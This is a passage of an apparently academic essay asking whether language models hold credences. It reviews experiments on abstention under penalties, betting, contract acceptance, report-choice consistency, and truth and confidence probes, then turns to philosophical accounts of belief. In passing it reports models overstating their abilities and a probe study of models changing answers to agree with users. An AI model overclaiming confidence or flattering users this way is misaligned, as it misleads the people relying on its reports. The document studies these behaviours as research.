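The older models tested in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could evidently do the calculation needed to apply the penalty, but mostly didn't apply it when they also had a question to answer. In the most extreme condition, a right answer scored zero and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with a gamble on one of four boxes, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

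Splitting the task into three prompts improved scores. The model answered the question in the first, estimated its confidence in the second and decided whether to answer in the third. With a penalty of 8 points, GPT-4o's average score on GPQA rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same steps in a single prompt did not consistently improve scores.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models with an equivalent rule, in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns *t*. A model should answer only if its confidence is above *t*. The main tests used 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered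 abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have led the models to abstain more.

Moon then showed the models their own answers, told them how likely each one was to be right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. Even then, their choices barely depended on the threshold. The models averaged 0.037 on a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0. Two models with 14 billion parameters did much better, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their answers without being given the probabilities, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

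Larger models seem to respond more to the stakes. According to Moon, Kalai and colleagues reported in 2026 that four frontier models abstained more as the stated confidence threshold for answering rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four would have scored higher by always abstaining.

Models may also respond to some payoffs more than others. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0.4 and a wrong answer loses 1. The model should answer only if its confidence is above 0.7. If a wrong answer loses 100 points instead, the threshold rises to about 0.99. But *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the payoffs for GPT-5 mini and found that its willingness to answer depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for mistakes. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number had almost no effect, which is correct, since it doesn't change the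 threshold.

### Bets, searches and challenges

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) looked at other kinds of choice in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They measured the confidence of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared it with what the models did in separate conversations.

The first test was betting. As a warm-up, the models had $100 to bet on a fair coin where the market probability of heads was 25%. A bettor who values every dollar equally should bet all $100 on heads, while one with logarithmic utility, who values each extra dollar less, should bet $33. Most of the models bet close to these amounts.

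The models did much worse on real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model chose the side favoured by its own measured confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in most of their bets.

The researchers measured confidence without showing the models the market price, which is itself evidence, so a model could reasonably revise its estimate after seeing the price. But moving partway towards the market doesn't change which side to bet on. If a model's estimate is 80% and the market's is 60%, any estimate in between is still above 60%. Some of the errors may come from betting on the more likely outcome instead of the underpriced one. A model that gives an event 80% when the market gives it 90% should bet against it, even though the event is likely by the model's own estimate. The warm-up couldn't reveal this mistake because the two sides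 of a fair coin are equally likely.

However, the models mostly chose the same side of a bet whether they were instructed to value money proportionally or logarithmically (a correlation of about 0.9). Something fairly stable guided their bets, even if it wasn't the confidence that the researchers had measured.

In the second test, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool said to give correct answers, with instructions to search only if they were unsure. In the third, a user told them that their answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether they kept it. A consistent model should search less and keep its answers more often as its confidence rises. Most models did so to a moderate degree. In the search test, though, Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities had almost no relationship to whether the model searched. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were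 the most consistent when challenged, while the Gemini models were no more consistent than much smaller open models.

Better-calibrated models didn't reliably make more consistent choices. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 and ranged from −0.46 to 0.69, depending on the test and the measure of confidence. The average correlation between consistency and performance on the task was higher, at 0.51. Correlations across seven models are very rough, so they don't show that calibration and consistency are unrelated. But a model can have one without the other, since calibration is how well confidence matches the truth and consistency is how well choices match confidence. An overconfident forecaster, for example, may still bet exactly as much as his confidence justifies.

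### Accepting work that might fail

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models how likely they were to solve each of a set of Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, although most gave somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks they could do.

The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row, in 512 different sequences. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, so to maximise its average profit, a model should have accepted a contract only if its chance of success was above 50%. Half of the tasks were too hard for the models. After each accepted contract, the researchers told the model whether it had succeeded.

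Some models learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, mainly because it accepted less work and not because it got better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Every model was still overconfident after nine contracts. In a separate experiment with longer software tasks, the models gave a new estimate after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

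Still, the models' decisions about contracts were largely consistent with their stated probabilities. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues found the cutoff in stated probability that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These cutoffs correctly classified nearly all of the decisions.

The contrast with the betting results may be due to how the researchers asked the models for their confidence. In the contract experiment, the models wrote a likelihood of success and then a decision in the same reply, so the number was already in the text when they chose, whereas Pal and colleagues measured confidence in a separate conversation. A cutoff will also fit well if a model accepts almost everything, because a very low cutoff then classifies nearly all its decisions correctly. The payoffs in the contract experiment never changed, so it shows that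 the models had a cutoff but not that they would move it if a failure cost $9.

### Credence or value

Barkan and colleagues also used the cutoffs to work out how much the models valued money. At the cutoff, accepting and declining should be equally good. If *p<sub>T</sub>* is the cutoff, *w* the profit so far and *u* the value the model places on each amount, then

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1 - p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

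Suppose a model with no profit so far accepts a contract that could gain or lose $1 only if it states a probability of gain above 0.7. If having nothing is worth 0 and having $1 is worth 1, then losing $1 must be worth −0.7/0.3, or −2.33. By this method, all the models were risk averse, because a loss counted for more than an equal gain.

But the same choices would make sense if the model cared equally about gains and losses and said 70% when its credence was 50%. Sonnet 3.5, for instance, accepted far fewer contracts after some failures but lowered its stated probabilities only slightly. The researchers take this as a sign of strong risk aversion, but the model's credences may have fallen further than its stated probabilities. Choices alone can't show which explanation is right, because lower confidence and a greater dislike of losing have the same effect on them. *UtilityBench* (2026) mentions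 a similar distinction in Weber and Hsee's 1998 research on people, between how risky something seems to them and how they feel about the risk.

The same problem affects the tests with penalties. A model that states 70% confidence and answers at a penalty of 9 may really be more than 90% confident. Or it may not care about the points, like someone who answers every quiz question for fun. Or it may have a credence and care about the score, but fail to weigh one against the other as instructed.

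In some of the experiments, a right answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, so refusing is best unless the model is completely certain. Models answer anyway, which a lack of credences can't easily explain. They could also follow the rule, since they refused the equivalent gamble. The most likely explanation is that a question prompts them to answer, as one would expect if post-training mostly rewarded answers.

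Another test doesn't require measuring confidence. A model whose confidence and values stay the same should never decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a higher one. The small models that Moon tested made this kind of reversal on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%. Moon points out that the stated threshold might have changed the models' confidence. But that would also be a defect, since a bigger penalty isn't evidence that an answer is wrong.

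Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. A lower threshold should lead to more answers, but the model answered only 17% of questions at 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training, compared with 31% at 0.5. Asking for short replies raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but asking for short replies had the same effect on it. The training seems to have taught the model to react to particular wordings more than to weigh its confidence against the stakes.

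These failures are therefore stronger evidence against stable values, or against reliable instruction-following, than against credences. On Elliott's view, a system can have credences without desires, so announcing a penalty tests for credences only if the model treats the penalty as something to avoid. But anyone who defends the models this way needs a case where their confidence combines properly with a value. GPT-4o's improvement with separate prompts is the best candidate here, though the confidence was a number already written in the text, so the last step was partly arithmetic.

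### Confidence without a moving threshold

Kumaran and colleagues' evidence that confidence drives abstention is compatible with this. Their prompts never required the models to work out a threshold from a stated penalty. Confidence can largely determine which questions a model declines even if the penalty has little effect on how many it declines. Such a model is like a person who takes an umbrella whenever she is more than 25% confident of rain, regardless of how much rain would damage her clothes.

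Writing its confidence down may also help a model use it. When Zong and colleagues stopped asking GPT-5 mini to state its confidence, the share of questions it answered fell from 56% to 25%, and its abstentions were less concentrated on the questions it would have got wrong. When Pal and colleagues asked open models to end their answers with a confidence percentage, the models became more consistent about which answers they defended. If a model uses its confidence mainly after stating it, an experiment that measures confidence and choices in separate conversations may miss a connection that exists within a single one.

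## Whether one state lies behind reports and choices

A credence has to be a single state that shapes both what a person says and what she does. A language model might have one mechanism for the probabilities it states and another for its choices. It would then resemble a physicist who tells her friends that her brakes might fail but drives to work as usual.

Comparing one measure of confidence with one kind of choice can't settle whether a single state lies behind a model's reports and choices. Researchers have therefore compared reports with choices across many cases and looked for such a state inside the network.

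### Reports that fit the choices

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ask whether a model's choices could be those of a roughly rational agent who holds the probabilities the model states. They assume almost nothing about what this agent wants and allow its choices to be partly random, but they still prove that it must meet two conditions, which can be called sufficiency and monotonicity.

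Sufficiency means that the reported probability contains all the information about the outcome that the choice reveals. Imagine a doctor who gives 20 patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but sends only some of them for tests, and those patients turn out to be ill far more often than the rest. She has evidently noticed something that her 30% leaves out. If *θ* is whether the patient has the disease, *a* is the action and *r* is the reported probability, the condition is

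$$a \perp \theta \mid r, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad P(\theta \mid r, a) = P(\theta \mid r)$$

A model that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass this test, because its actions would carry no information about anything. Monotonicity rules out such a model. It requires choices to shift steadily, as the report rises, towards actions that are worth more if the patient has the disease. Let *q<sub>a</sub>*(*r*) be the probability of action *a* when the report is *r*, and let *d<sub>a</sub>* be how much more the action is worth if the disease is present than if it is absent. Then for any two reports *r* < *r*′,

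$$\sum_a q_a(r)\,d_a \le \sum_a q_a(r')\,d_a$$

Suppose *d* is 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.6 for deferring the decision and 0 for ruling the disease out. When a model reports 20%, it takes these actions with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the sum of each probability times its *d* is 0.28. When it reports 60%, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the sum is 0.78, so its choices have moved in the right direction. Researchers don't need to know the values of *d*. A model passes if the sum rises with the reported probability for at least one set of values that are not all equal.

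Yamin and colleagues tested four models on diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times, and the models gave their probabilities and chose their actions in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To see how much the actions added, the researchers predicted the true condition from the report alone and then from the report and the action together:

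| Model | Average reduction in error from adding the action | Monotonicity over four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 6.2% | 2 strict, 2 weak |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 4.9% | 2 strict, 2 weak |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 strict, 1 weak |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 strict, 1 weak, 1 failed |

Nine combinations passed monotonicity strictly, meaning the sum clearly rose from each group of reports to the next. Six passed weakly, meaning the sum may sometimes have stayed level, and one failed. All four models passed only weakly on diabetes.

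The failures of sufficiency were mostly small. Adding the action clearly improved the predictions in only half of the 16 combinations. A model can also fail this test when a single credence produces both its reports and its actions. Suppose its credence that a patient has the disease is 0.2 for some patients and 0.4 for others, both correct, but it rounds both to "30%" when asked. If it acts only when its credence is above 0.3, then 40% of the patients it acts on will have the disease, compared with 20% of the others. Its actions therefore help predict who has the disease, even when its reports are already known.

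Passing would not prove a common state either. Yamin and colleagues show that a test can check only these two conditions if it uses just reports, actions and outcomes and assumes nothing about what the model values. Such a test cannot distinguish a model that meets both conditions from some roughly rational agent with the stated credences. But a model with two separate mechanisms, each responding well to the patient's symptoms, could also meet both, as could a model that skilfully misreported its confidence.

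### One number for sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder allow for rounding and noise by treating every response, including the stated probability, as an imperfect reading of a hidden number, *z*. They infer *z* from some of a model's 16 responses to a case about kidney disease, the game Werewolf or a social science experiment. For capable models, *z* predicts the other responses well, whether the researchers predict decisions from probability judgements or the reverse.

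A single number could encode any set of responses if the researchers were free to interpret it differently for each one. Smolin and Wilder limit this freedom by requiring the chance of a "yes" decision to rise with *z*. They also check whether *z* has the same meaning in different decisions. Twelve of the 13 decisions belong to matched sets of three. In one set, a prompt tells the model to screen a patient for kidney disease if the probability of disease is at least 10%. Another states that missing a case is nine times as costly as screening a healthy patient. The third offers a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when

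$$9p > 1 - p, \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.1$$

The same calculation applies to the costs, so all three prompts have the same threshold. The other sets have thresholds of 5%, 20% and 33.3%.

The researchers estimated the value of *z* at which each model switched from "no" to "yes". GPT-5.6 Terra's switching points were close to the instructed thresholds in all three versions. Qwen3 32B's were further away, and Gemma 3 4B's were further still. The weaker models also showed framing effects, meaning that equivalent descriptions of a decision led to different choices. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the same decision when the prompt didn't describe it as a bet.

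A model's decisions may vary with the framing even if its credence stays the same, just as someone who dislikes gambling may refuse a bet that her credence favours. The weaker models' decisions still rose with *z* in every framing, so the same hidden number may lie behind all of them, with the wording changing the threshold it has to reach. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but may not hold them as probabilities.

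GPT-5.6 Terra did much better here than most models did when they faced penalties for wrong answers. It is a newer model, but the task was also easier in two ways. The model was deciding about a patient or a player, so it didn't have to withhold an answer of its own. The prompts also told it to reason in writing before deciding, so it could estimate a probability, work out the threshold and compare the two. Its success shows that it reaches similar probabilities in separate conversations and acts on them, but it may do the weighing in its written reasoning.

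The most demanding test was to predict kinds of decisions that the statistical model had not been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder fitted the relation between *z* and the decisions on two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third, and did the same with the three domains. The predictions remained very accurate for the most capable language models but became much worse for the weaker ones. In the capable models, *z* relates to choices in much the same way whether the subject is kidney disease or a party game.

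Smolin and Wilder also applied the sufficiency condition with *z* in place of the stated probability. Capable models' decisions then carried little information about the truth beyond *z*. This fits the idea that rounding and noise caused some of the failures that Yamin and colleagues found. However, Smolin and Wilder had estimated *z* partly from those same decisions, which makes the condition easier to meet.

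### The weights or the run

If a model has a common state, the state might belong to its weights, which all its conversations share, or to a single run together with the text produced so far. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment, described earlier, favours the second possibility, because about half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on the preceding reasoning. For example, half of the variation would depend on the reasoning if a model answered 20% and 40% after one piece of reasoning, and 40% and 60% after another.

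In a further experiment, they collected all 16 responses after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Responses that followed the same reasoning predicted one another better, sometimes much better, than responses that followed different reasoning about the same case. But even responses that followed different reasoning usually predicted one another to some extent. The weights seem to limit which responses are likely, and the reasoning in a given run determines which of them the model gives.

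People are similar when a question takes some working out. If you ask a friend whether 391 is prime, she probably won't have any definite confidence until she tries dividing it. If she tries 3, 7, 11 and 13, she may become fairly sure that it is prime. If she also tries 17, she will find that it isn't. Her knowledge of arithmetic is the same in both cases, but her credence depends on which numbers she happened to try.

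By contrast, for a fact that needs no working out, such as who directed *Fight Club*, most runs may start with nearly the same confidence, so it does little harm to say that the model has that confidence. Smolin and Wilder also mention that beliefs might belong to a persona the model adopts, but their experiment doesn't test this.

Some of the mismatches that Yamin and colleagues found may therefore come from differences between runs. If a model reasoned its way to 20% in the conversation where it reported a probability and to 40% in the one where it acted, its action would not match its report, even if it had a single credence in each run and acted on it.

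### What a good prediction leaves open

The number *z* summarises a model's behaviour, so its success at predicting reports and choices doesn't show that the same state causes both. A model could have one circuit that turns a patient's age and medical history into a stated probability, and another that turns them into a decision about screening. If both circuits responded to the facts in nearly the same way, reports and decisions would vary together from patient to patient, and adding a second hidden number would barely improve the predictions.

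The branching experiment partly addresses whether one state lies behind reports and decisions, because the two moved together even when the patient stayed the same and only the reasoning changed. But separate circuits for reports and decisions could have agreed because both used the reasoning text that the model had produced.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. The results may be enough for philosophers who hold that having beliefs is just being predictable in this way. A functionalist would also need to know whether changing the suspected state inside the model changes both the reports and the choices.

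### Standards for an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue for looking inside language models because the usual external measures of belief work poorly on them. Economists pay people for the accuracy of their forecasts, but a model can't receive money and might not care about it. But researchers can read and change every number in the network, which nobody can do with a brain.

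"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four criteria for deciding whether an internal representation is like a belief. *Accuracy* requires it to sort true statements from false ones on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. *Coherence* requires it to be roughly consistent, to stay the same when someone rewords a statement, and to extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". *Uniformity* requires the same way of reading the representation to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. *Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output.

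In one thought experiment about whether a model uses a representation, researchers ask the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. They then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model switches its recommendation from the umbrella to the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation.

A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and meeting one of them proves little. In 2023 the computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that sorted true statements from false ones very accurately. Herrmann and Levinstein found that the probes' accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the set included statements with "not" in them. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original statements.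 Coherence alone is also not enough, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be about as consistent as a representation of what is true.

These standards overlap with the functional role of a credence but don't match it. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, so a state could meet all four standards without responding properly to new evidence. They also include uniformity, which the role doesn't require, because a representation that took a different form in every subject would be hard for researchers to find. A functionalist could accept that credences about cities and credences about numbers are realised by different states in the same model. The role requires that, for a given proposition, the same state shapes both the model's reports and its choices.

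### Internal directions for truth

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026) tested uniformity by training a separate probe on every layer of small Llama and Gemma models. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" labeled nearly all true negated statements false and nearly all false ones true. By the middle layers, the probes classified both affirmative and negated statements correctly. The early probes seem to have found a feature of the wording that the network separates from truth in later layers.

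The direction for truth appeared early for simple facts but much later for sums and for statements that required the model to count cities in a list. It was reliable mainly where the model only had to recall facts. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that earlier claims of a universal direction for truth were too strong.

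Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found more uniformity in Llama 3.3 70B. They used five kinds of statement, which were true or false by definition, as matters of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction or as ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But it could barely detect when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user, ranking only about 55% of pairs correctly, where chance is 50%. A probe trained on all five kinds together with examples of these changed answers worked on all of them. They conclude that models have some directions that track truth in general and others that track it only in particular areas.

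They then added these directions to the activity of a smaller Llama model as it answered factual questions. On average, the specialised directions raised the odds of the right answer against a wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered them by about 7%, so it did worst on use even though it best met the standard of uniformity. They suggest that the general direction may be only a blend of the specialised ones, which are the ones the model actually uses, or that it may also carry information about agreeing with users, which didn't help with these questions. The effects are too small to establish much about what the model normally relies on.

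A truth probe doesn't necessarily measure a credence either, even when it outputs a number between 0 and 1. Dies and colleagues, whose probes output such numbers, treat them as estimates of how much a model's internal activity supports a statement, not as direct observations of a single hidden set of credences.

### Internal directions for confidence

Other researchers look for the model's confidence in its own answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a forecasting model's stated confidence with a probe of its internal activity. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe was better calibrated, with an error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. The paper presents this as evidence that the model's internal state contains well-calibrated confidence that its statements distort.

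The probe's training data included whether each answer was right, so it may have learned its calibration from those results. The probe and the stated confidence both ranked right answers above wrong ones in about 76% of pairs. Someone who knew the model's record could correct its statements by reading "93%" as "70%", without finding any hidden credence. A better-calibrated number is evidence of a separate internal state only if it contains information that the stated number lacks, or if changing that state changes what the model does.

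*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) gives a more direct argument for separate states. Miao and Ungar studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one, Qwen2.5 7B, they trained one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. They compared the two probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Steering along the direction for stated confidence could move Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence on mathematics problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%.

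On this evidence, one state drives what these models say about their confidence, and a different one best predicts whether they will be right. This would help explain why their stated confidence is often poorly calibrated. Miao and Ungar also built a separate system that reads the signal that best predicts accuracy and steers the model's stated confidence to match it. Calibration error fell by a factor of four to seven, so the models already contained information that could make their statements more accurate.

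However, directions at right angles can still carry much the same information. On a graph of people's heights and weights, the axes are at right angles, but tall people still tend to be heavier. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity was a rather poor guide to whether a probe trained on one kind of truth would work on another, while a version that accounted for how the activity varies was an almost perfect guide. Miao and Ungar's result also depends on the method. When they compared averages for high and low confidence with averages for high and low accuracy, the similarity reached 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and fell to −0.63 if it solved the problem in the same reply.

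### From stored confidence to choice

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced where stated confidence comes from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions. They wanted to know whether the model computes its confidence only when asked for it or earlier, as it answers. They concentrated on the line break just after the answer, before the point where the model must give its rating.

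Steering the activity at the line break raised or lowered the confidence the model later stated. Steering one token later had no effect, so disturbing the activity was not enough by itself. In another experiment, the researchers copied the activity at the line break from a question the model was unconfident about into one it was confident about. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

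They then blocked some of the connections between parts of the text. With a short prompt, blocking the connections from the question and answer to the place where the model gives its rating had no more effect than a control. Blocking the connections from the line break to that place changed about 21% of the ratings, roughly twice as many as the control did. The model therefore seems to store an assessment just after it answers and retrieve it when it gives a rating.

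This assessment contains more information than the token probabilities. Activity at the line break accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while several measures based on the answer's token probabilities together accounted for 10%. Changing the activity at the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect on the rating. A successful probe isn't enough to show that the activity it reads affects the rating, because probes could also detect confidence at the token after the line break, where changing the activity had no effect.

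This stored assessment may also influence the model's choices. Kumaran could use activity in the same place to predict whether Gemma 4 31B would later withhold its answer. A probe of the activity just before the model answered was much less accurate, ranking only 68% of pairs correctly. So the information arises largely while the model answers, as the stored assessment does. Kumaran proposes that the stated confidence and the later choice both reflect a shared internal state, rather than the first causing the second.

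This is the most specific evidence yet for a shared state. However, the direction that best predicted the choice was at right angles to the one that best predicted whether the answer was correct, and the two signals were also almost independent in the answers Kumaran tested. If stated confidence and choice do share a state in this model, that state may carry little information about whether the answer is right.

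There may also be more than one state. Verbal confidence and calibrated confidence predict abstention separately, and their directions overlapped only partly, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the most relevant layers of Gemma 4. Each direction affected abstention even without the part they shared. In Gemma 3 the similarity was about 0.8, so the two were much harder to tell apart.

The steering experiments also don't show that the stored assessment normally supplies the activity that affects the choice. Kumaran took the directions from the activity just after the answer but added them at the end of a later prompt, where the model was choosing whether to give its answer or abstain. The result shows only that the choice responds to this kind of activity. Kumaran and colleagues had also steered Gemma 3 only at the point of choice. A stronger test would change the activity at the line break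 once, then ask for a rating in one copy of the conversation and a choice in another. If a single state lies behind both, lowering the stored confidence should lower the rating and increase abstention by about as much as a naturally lower confidence would.

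## What playing part of the role amounts to

A language model's confidence usually responds to evidence, has some effect on related conclusions and helps determine which questions the model declines to answer. But most models barely raise their threshold for answering when a mistake would be worse. Philosophers disagree about what to call a state that plays only part of a credence's role.

### Four descriptions that sound alike

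A low credence is still a complete credence. Someone who gives frost a 10% chance tonight has a credence in frost just as much as someone who gives it 90%. "Partial belief", which Ramsey used in the title of his 1929 note, is an old name for a credence of any strength, and a partial belief of 0.9 is also complete.

A system partly has a credence if it has a state that plays only some of a credence's role, or plays it poorly. A credence-like state resembles a credence in some of its causes and effects but is a different kind of state. For example, someone halfway through a French course partly speaks French, whereas someone who speaks only Catalan speaks a language similar to French, and getting better at Catalan would not turn it into French.

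The value of a credence therefore doesn't measure how fully a system has it. For example, a system could have a credence of 0.9 only partly.

### Two frost alarms

Imagine two computer systems, Gauge and Broker, that protect an orchard by lighting heaters on cold nights. The heaters cost £100 a night. Without them, a frost destroys £1,000 of fruit if the trees are in blossom and £200 if they are in bud. So when the trees are in blossom, the heaters are worth lighting if the chance of frost is above 10%, and when they are in bud, if it is above 50%.

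Frost forms on one night in ten. The evening sky is clear before 80% of frosty nights and 20% of other nights. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of frost is about 31% after a clear evening and 3% after an overcast one.

Gauge calculates these probabilities correctly and uses them to answer related questions, such as whether the farm road will be icy. But it lights the heaters only when frost is more likely than not, whatever state the trees are in. Broker weighs its probabilities correctly against the possible losses, but it ignores how rare frost is. It therefore gives frost a probability of 80% after a clear evening and 20% after an overcast one.

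| Evening | Trees | Correct choice | Gauge | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | In blossom | Light | Don't light (31%) | Light (80%) |
| Clear | In bud | Don't light | Don't light (31%) | Light (80%) |
| Overcast | In blossom | Don't light | Don't light (3%) | Light (20%) |
| Overcast | In bud | Don't light | Don't light (3%) | Don't light (20%) |

Gauge is a simplified version of the models that decline questions when they are unsure but decline hardly any more often when the penalty rises. Broker neglects base rates, as people often do and as a Llama model did when it estimated poker hands.

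### The strict view

On a strict reading of the functional role, neither system has credences, because each lacks a part of what defines them.

One objection is that people fall short too. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) recounts a famous experiment in which people read about a woman called Linda, who fitted the stereotype of a feminist. They rated it more probable that Linda was a feminist and a bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which cannot be true. People also misjudge bets, or refuse good ones because they dislike gambling. If such lapses meant that a state wasn't a credence, hardly anyone would have credences, even though philosophers introduced the idea to describe people.

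A defender of the strict view could require only rough performance of each part of the role. Broker then passes, because its confidence in frost rises when the sky clears and falls when clouds arrive. Gauge still fails, because the state of the trees makes no difference to what it does. This version has some appeal, since most people respond to stakes at least crudely. Someone who ignores a 3% chance of rain will not ignore a 3% chance that her plane will crash. But this version assumes, perhaps wrongly, that Gauge's fault lies in its confidence.

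### Near enough to the role

In 1972 Lewis explained his method of definition with the example of a detective who describes a murder by three people he calls X, Y and Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, they are X, Y and Z. If no trio comes close to fitting it, the names refer to nobody. But if the story fits one trio except for a detail or two, it is natural to say that the detective was talking about them and got the details wrong. Likewise, a credence can be whatever state comes close enough to playing the role, provided no other state comes equally close.

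Gauge's probability has a good claim to be a credence by this standard. It responds to evidence, supports inferences and triggers the heaters when it is high enough. Gauge's choices would also be right for an owner who always stood to lose £200. So Gauge may have a real credence in frost but a mistaken estimate of the fruit's value.

On Elliott's account, whether Gauge's probability plays its part depends on how it would guide choices if Gauge had other values. If an engineer could change one setting to make Gauge light the heaters at 10% instead of 50%, the probability would already be playing its part. But a barometer with an adjustable alarm would pass the same test, which suggests that one adjustable choice isn't enough. The probability should be able to combine with many different values, in choices about more than heaters.

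Broker spends money as if frost were 80% likely, and nothing else in the system guides its spending in that way. The 80% is therefore the nearest thing Broker has to a credence in frost, and it is badly wrong as a credence. The number could also be interpreted as an accurate measure of how typical a clear evening is of frost, since the sky is clear before 80% of frosty nights, but Broker doesn't use it that way.

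Language models pose a harder problem for this view because they may contain more than one good candidate for credence. Verbal and calibrated confidence each help predict whether a model will abstain, and steering along either one's direction affected that choice even with the part the two directions share removed. If the detective's story fitted two trios equally well, nobody could say which trio he meant. Similarly, a model could lack a definite credence because two of its states come close to playing the role.

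It is also vague how closely something must fit the role to count as a credence. Weighting the different parts of the role, as Elliott does, could make this precise, but he offered his numbers only as an illustration.

### In-between cases

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes "in-between" cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that a person has a belief or that she lacks it. Schwitzgebel (2008) gives the example of someone who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but often acts as if she thought otherwise.

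Schwitzgebel's view of belief allows for such cases. *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* describes believing that plaid dungarees are hideous as being disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted by them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. He compares beliefs to personality traits. If a man chats happily with strangers but dreads parties, we can describe exactly what he is like without deciding whether he is really an extravert.

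Schwitzgebel writes about belief, but his view extends easily to credence. Gauge resembles the person whose actions don't match her words. It reports a 31% chance of frost and draws the right conclusions about the road, but it won't spend £100 to prevent an expected loss of about £310. So it would be misleading to say without qualification that Gauge has a credence of 0.31, and equally so to say that it has no view about frost.

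Broker is closer to a clear case, because it does nearly everything that someone 80% confident of frost would do. On Schwitzgebel's view, how Broker came to be so confident doesn't matter in itself, but how it responds to further evidence does. Its responses fit the pattern imperfectly, because a person who learned that frosts had become much rarer should become less confident, while Broker would stay at 80%.

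This view differs from Lewis's in how it treats facts about a system's internal workings. If an engineer finds that Gauge stores an accurate probability and a faulty cutoff, a functionalist can conclude from this that the credence is intact. Schwitzgebel excludes low-level architecture from what makes something a belief, so the finding matters to him only if it reveals more about what Gauge would do. He also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief, so for him a system with no experiences could be an in-between believer at best, however well it updated and chose.

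An in-between case also differs from a credence of 0.5. Someone who thinks frost is as likely as not has a definite credence, whereas in an in-between case there is no fact about whether the person has that credence.

### Predicting well enough

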